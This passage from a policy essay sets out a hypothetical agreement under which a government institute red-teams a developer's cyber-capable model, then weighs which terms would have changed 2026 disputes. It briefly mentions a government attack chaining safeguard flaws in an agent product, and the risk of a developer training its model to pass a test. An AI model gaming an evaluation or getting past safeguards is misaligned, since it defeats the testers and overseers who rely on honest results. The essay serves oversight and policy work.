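A statute wouldn't satisfy every developer. If Congress expressly allowed a use that Anthropic considers wrong, Anthropic could still refuse to supply its AI for that use, but could no longer say that it was only waiting for Congress to legislate. Government lawyers would still interpret the statute in secret for classified programmes. Congress could require the department to send those interpretations to the congressional intelligence and armed services committees, whose members can read classified material.

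### A worked agreement

Suppose a developer that refuses all weapons work has built a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A civilian government institute wants to know whether the model could break into a company's network on its own, and it asks for a version that doesn't refuse requests. The terms that follow are invented, though most have a precedent.

The developer hosts the model on its own servers, cut off from the internet, and gives named testers accounts that expire after 30 days. The testers attack a simulated network on the same servers. They need only what Charnock and colleagues call black-box access, so the weights stay with the developer. If part of the test is classified, the institute runs an encrypted copy of the model on a machine with no connection to any operational network. Staff from both sides watch the installation and deletion.

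The agreement allows three activities: measuring the model's skill on the simulated network, testing the developer's safeguards and reporting any flaws. It also names the forbidden activities most likely to cause disputes. Testers may not use the model on real targets or real intelligence, or to train another model. No agency may use the findings to decide whether to buy from the developer or exclude it. If the government wants to use the model to search government networks for flaws, it must sign a separate contract. An NSA expert may join the testers but must personally accept the same terms and may not take the model's answers back to the NSA.

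Logging is difficult because each side has information it wants to keep from the other. The developer could read every query run on its own servers and train its next model to pass the test, so only two members of its security staff may open those logs, and only when they suspect a breach. The institute keeps the logs for the classified machine, and a cleared auditor whom both sides accept reads a sample each week.

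The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends for a similar job would be a poor choice of auditor here because they have Pentagon contracts. The Commerce Department's inspector general might be a better choice.

The developer receives the full results within a week, including every working attack on its safeguards, because it has to fix them. Such results can be dangerous if they leak. In 2025 CAISI combined several flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, into an attack that succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Other agencies receive only the score and a description of the danger, without the prompts. The institute may send the same summary to an allied institute if the developer agrees. The public gets a version once the developer has fixed the safeguards, or after 90 days.

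On the twelfth day, the defence ministry cancels its own contract with the developer because the developer refuses to do weapons work, and tells all agencies to stop using the company's products. The agreement defines testing as separate from procurement and operational use, so the institute's lawyers have a written basis for continuing the tests, which run to the thirtieth day. Either side must give 90 days' notice to leave the wider agreement over a dispute about uses, and the ministry can't demand the test results to support its case.

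Either side may stop the tests immediately if it suspects a breach, such as an attack on a real network. The auditor then has three days to decide whether a breach occurred. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes a procedure for resolving disputes with its assessors. At the end, the institute deletes its copy. Both sides promise to keep warning each other about urgent dangers even if they never run another test together.

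A serious weakness of the agreement is that a president could order the institute to break it. The developer could sue, but a court might take months and would probably be reluctant to interfere in national security. Refusing to hand over the next model would be a more practical remedy, so the agreement protects the developer best when the government expects to want another model soon.

### Which terms would have changed events in 2026

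CAISI's agreement with Anthropic survived the break with the Pentagon, so a clause defining testing as separate from use would have changed little, except to settle whether the centre could run Claude during the five weeks before Judge Lin's order took effect. A fixed term for the centre's director and a rule against dismissal without cause would have mattered more, because they might have kept Burns in the job.

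A purpose limitation on test results would not have helped Anthropic much in court either. The D.C. Circuit relied on Claude's refusals at the CDC, and the limitation wouldn't have covered those because the CDC was an ordinary customer, not a tester.

In June, British testers needed an export-control exemption for allied testing institutes. Congress could add one to the AI Security and Innovation Act, whose draft already lets the centre share information with similar institutes in friendly countries. The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get models early. Clear criteria might have prevented the argument over the South Korean company that had Mythos, or at least made it happen before the company got access.

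Originator control might have helped or hurt in the September episode, depending on who counted as the originator. If the developers did, they could have decided for themselves to give UK AISI their new models. But the American official argued for going first because the companies are American, which comes close to treating the government as the originator. An agreement that didn't specify the originator would have given the White House another argument for making Britain wait.

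Only a statute on permitted uses would likely have prevented the original dispute, but it is much harder to obtain than a testing agreement, which a developer and an institute could sign without waiting for Congress.

The table leaves out verified evaluation, competition-law relief and incident-reporting duties, which deal with obstacles that would exist without a dispute over uses.

| Arrangement | Obstacle it removes | Trust it needs | Record |
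|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Fear that a test model will become a military tool, or that findings will count against the developer | That other agencies will obey the limit when nobody outside can check | Anthropic limited Mythos Preview partners to cybersecurity; compliance at the NSA is unknown |
| Civilian testing body set up by statute | A tester that the executive can close or redirect at will | That officials will not dismiss a director for political reasons | CAISI tested models without a statute; a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 |
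| Embedded evaluators | Dependence on testers from a government in the dispute | That evaluators will be frank about a company that chose them | METR has worked inside Anthropic since October 2026; OpenAI has narrower pilots |
| Mandatory testing | Either side's power to withhold testing as leverage | That the government will not use approval to punish a developer | No US law requires it; the EU can request access to models on its market |
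| Originator control and caveats | Fear of onward sharing and unwanted use | That recipients will respect conditions they could break unseen | Decades of use in intelligence, with failures; no known full use in AI testing |
| Statutes on permitted uses | The use dispute itself | That the government will interpret the law honestly in secret programmes | The House passed a bill on data purchases in 2024; none of the measures appears to be law |
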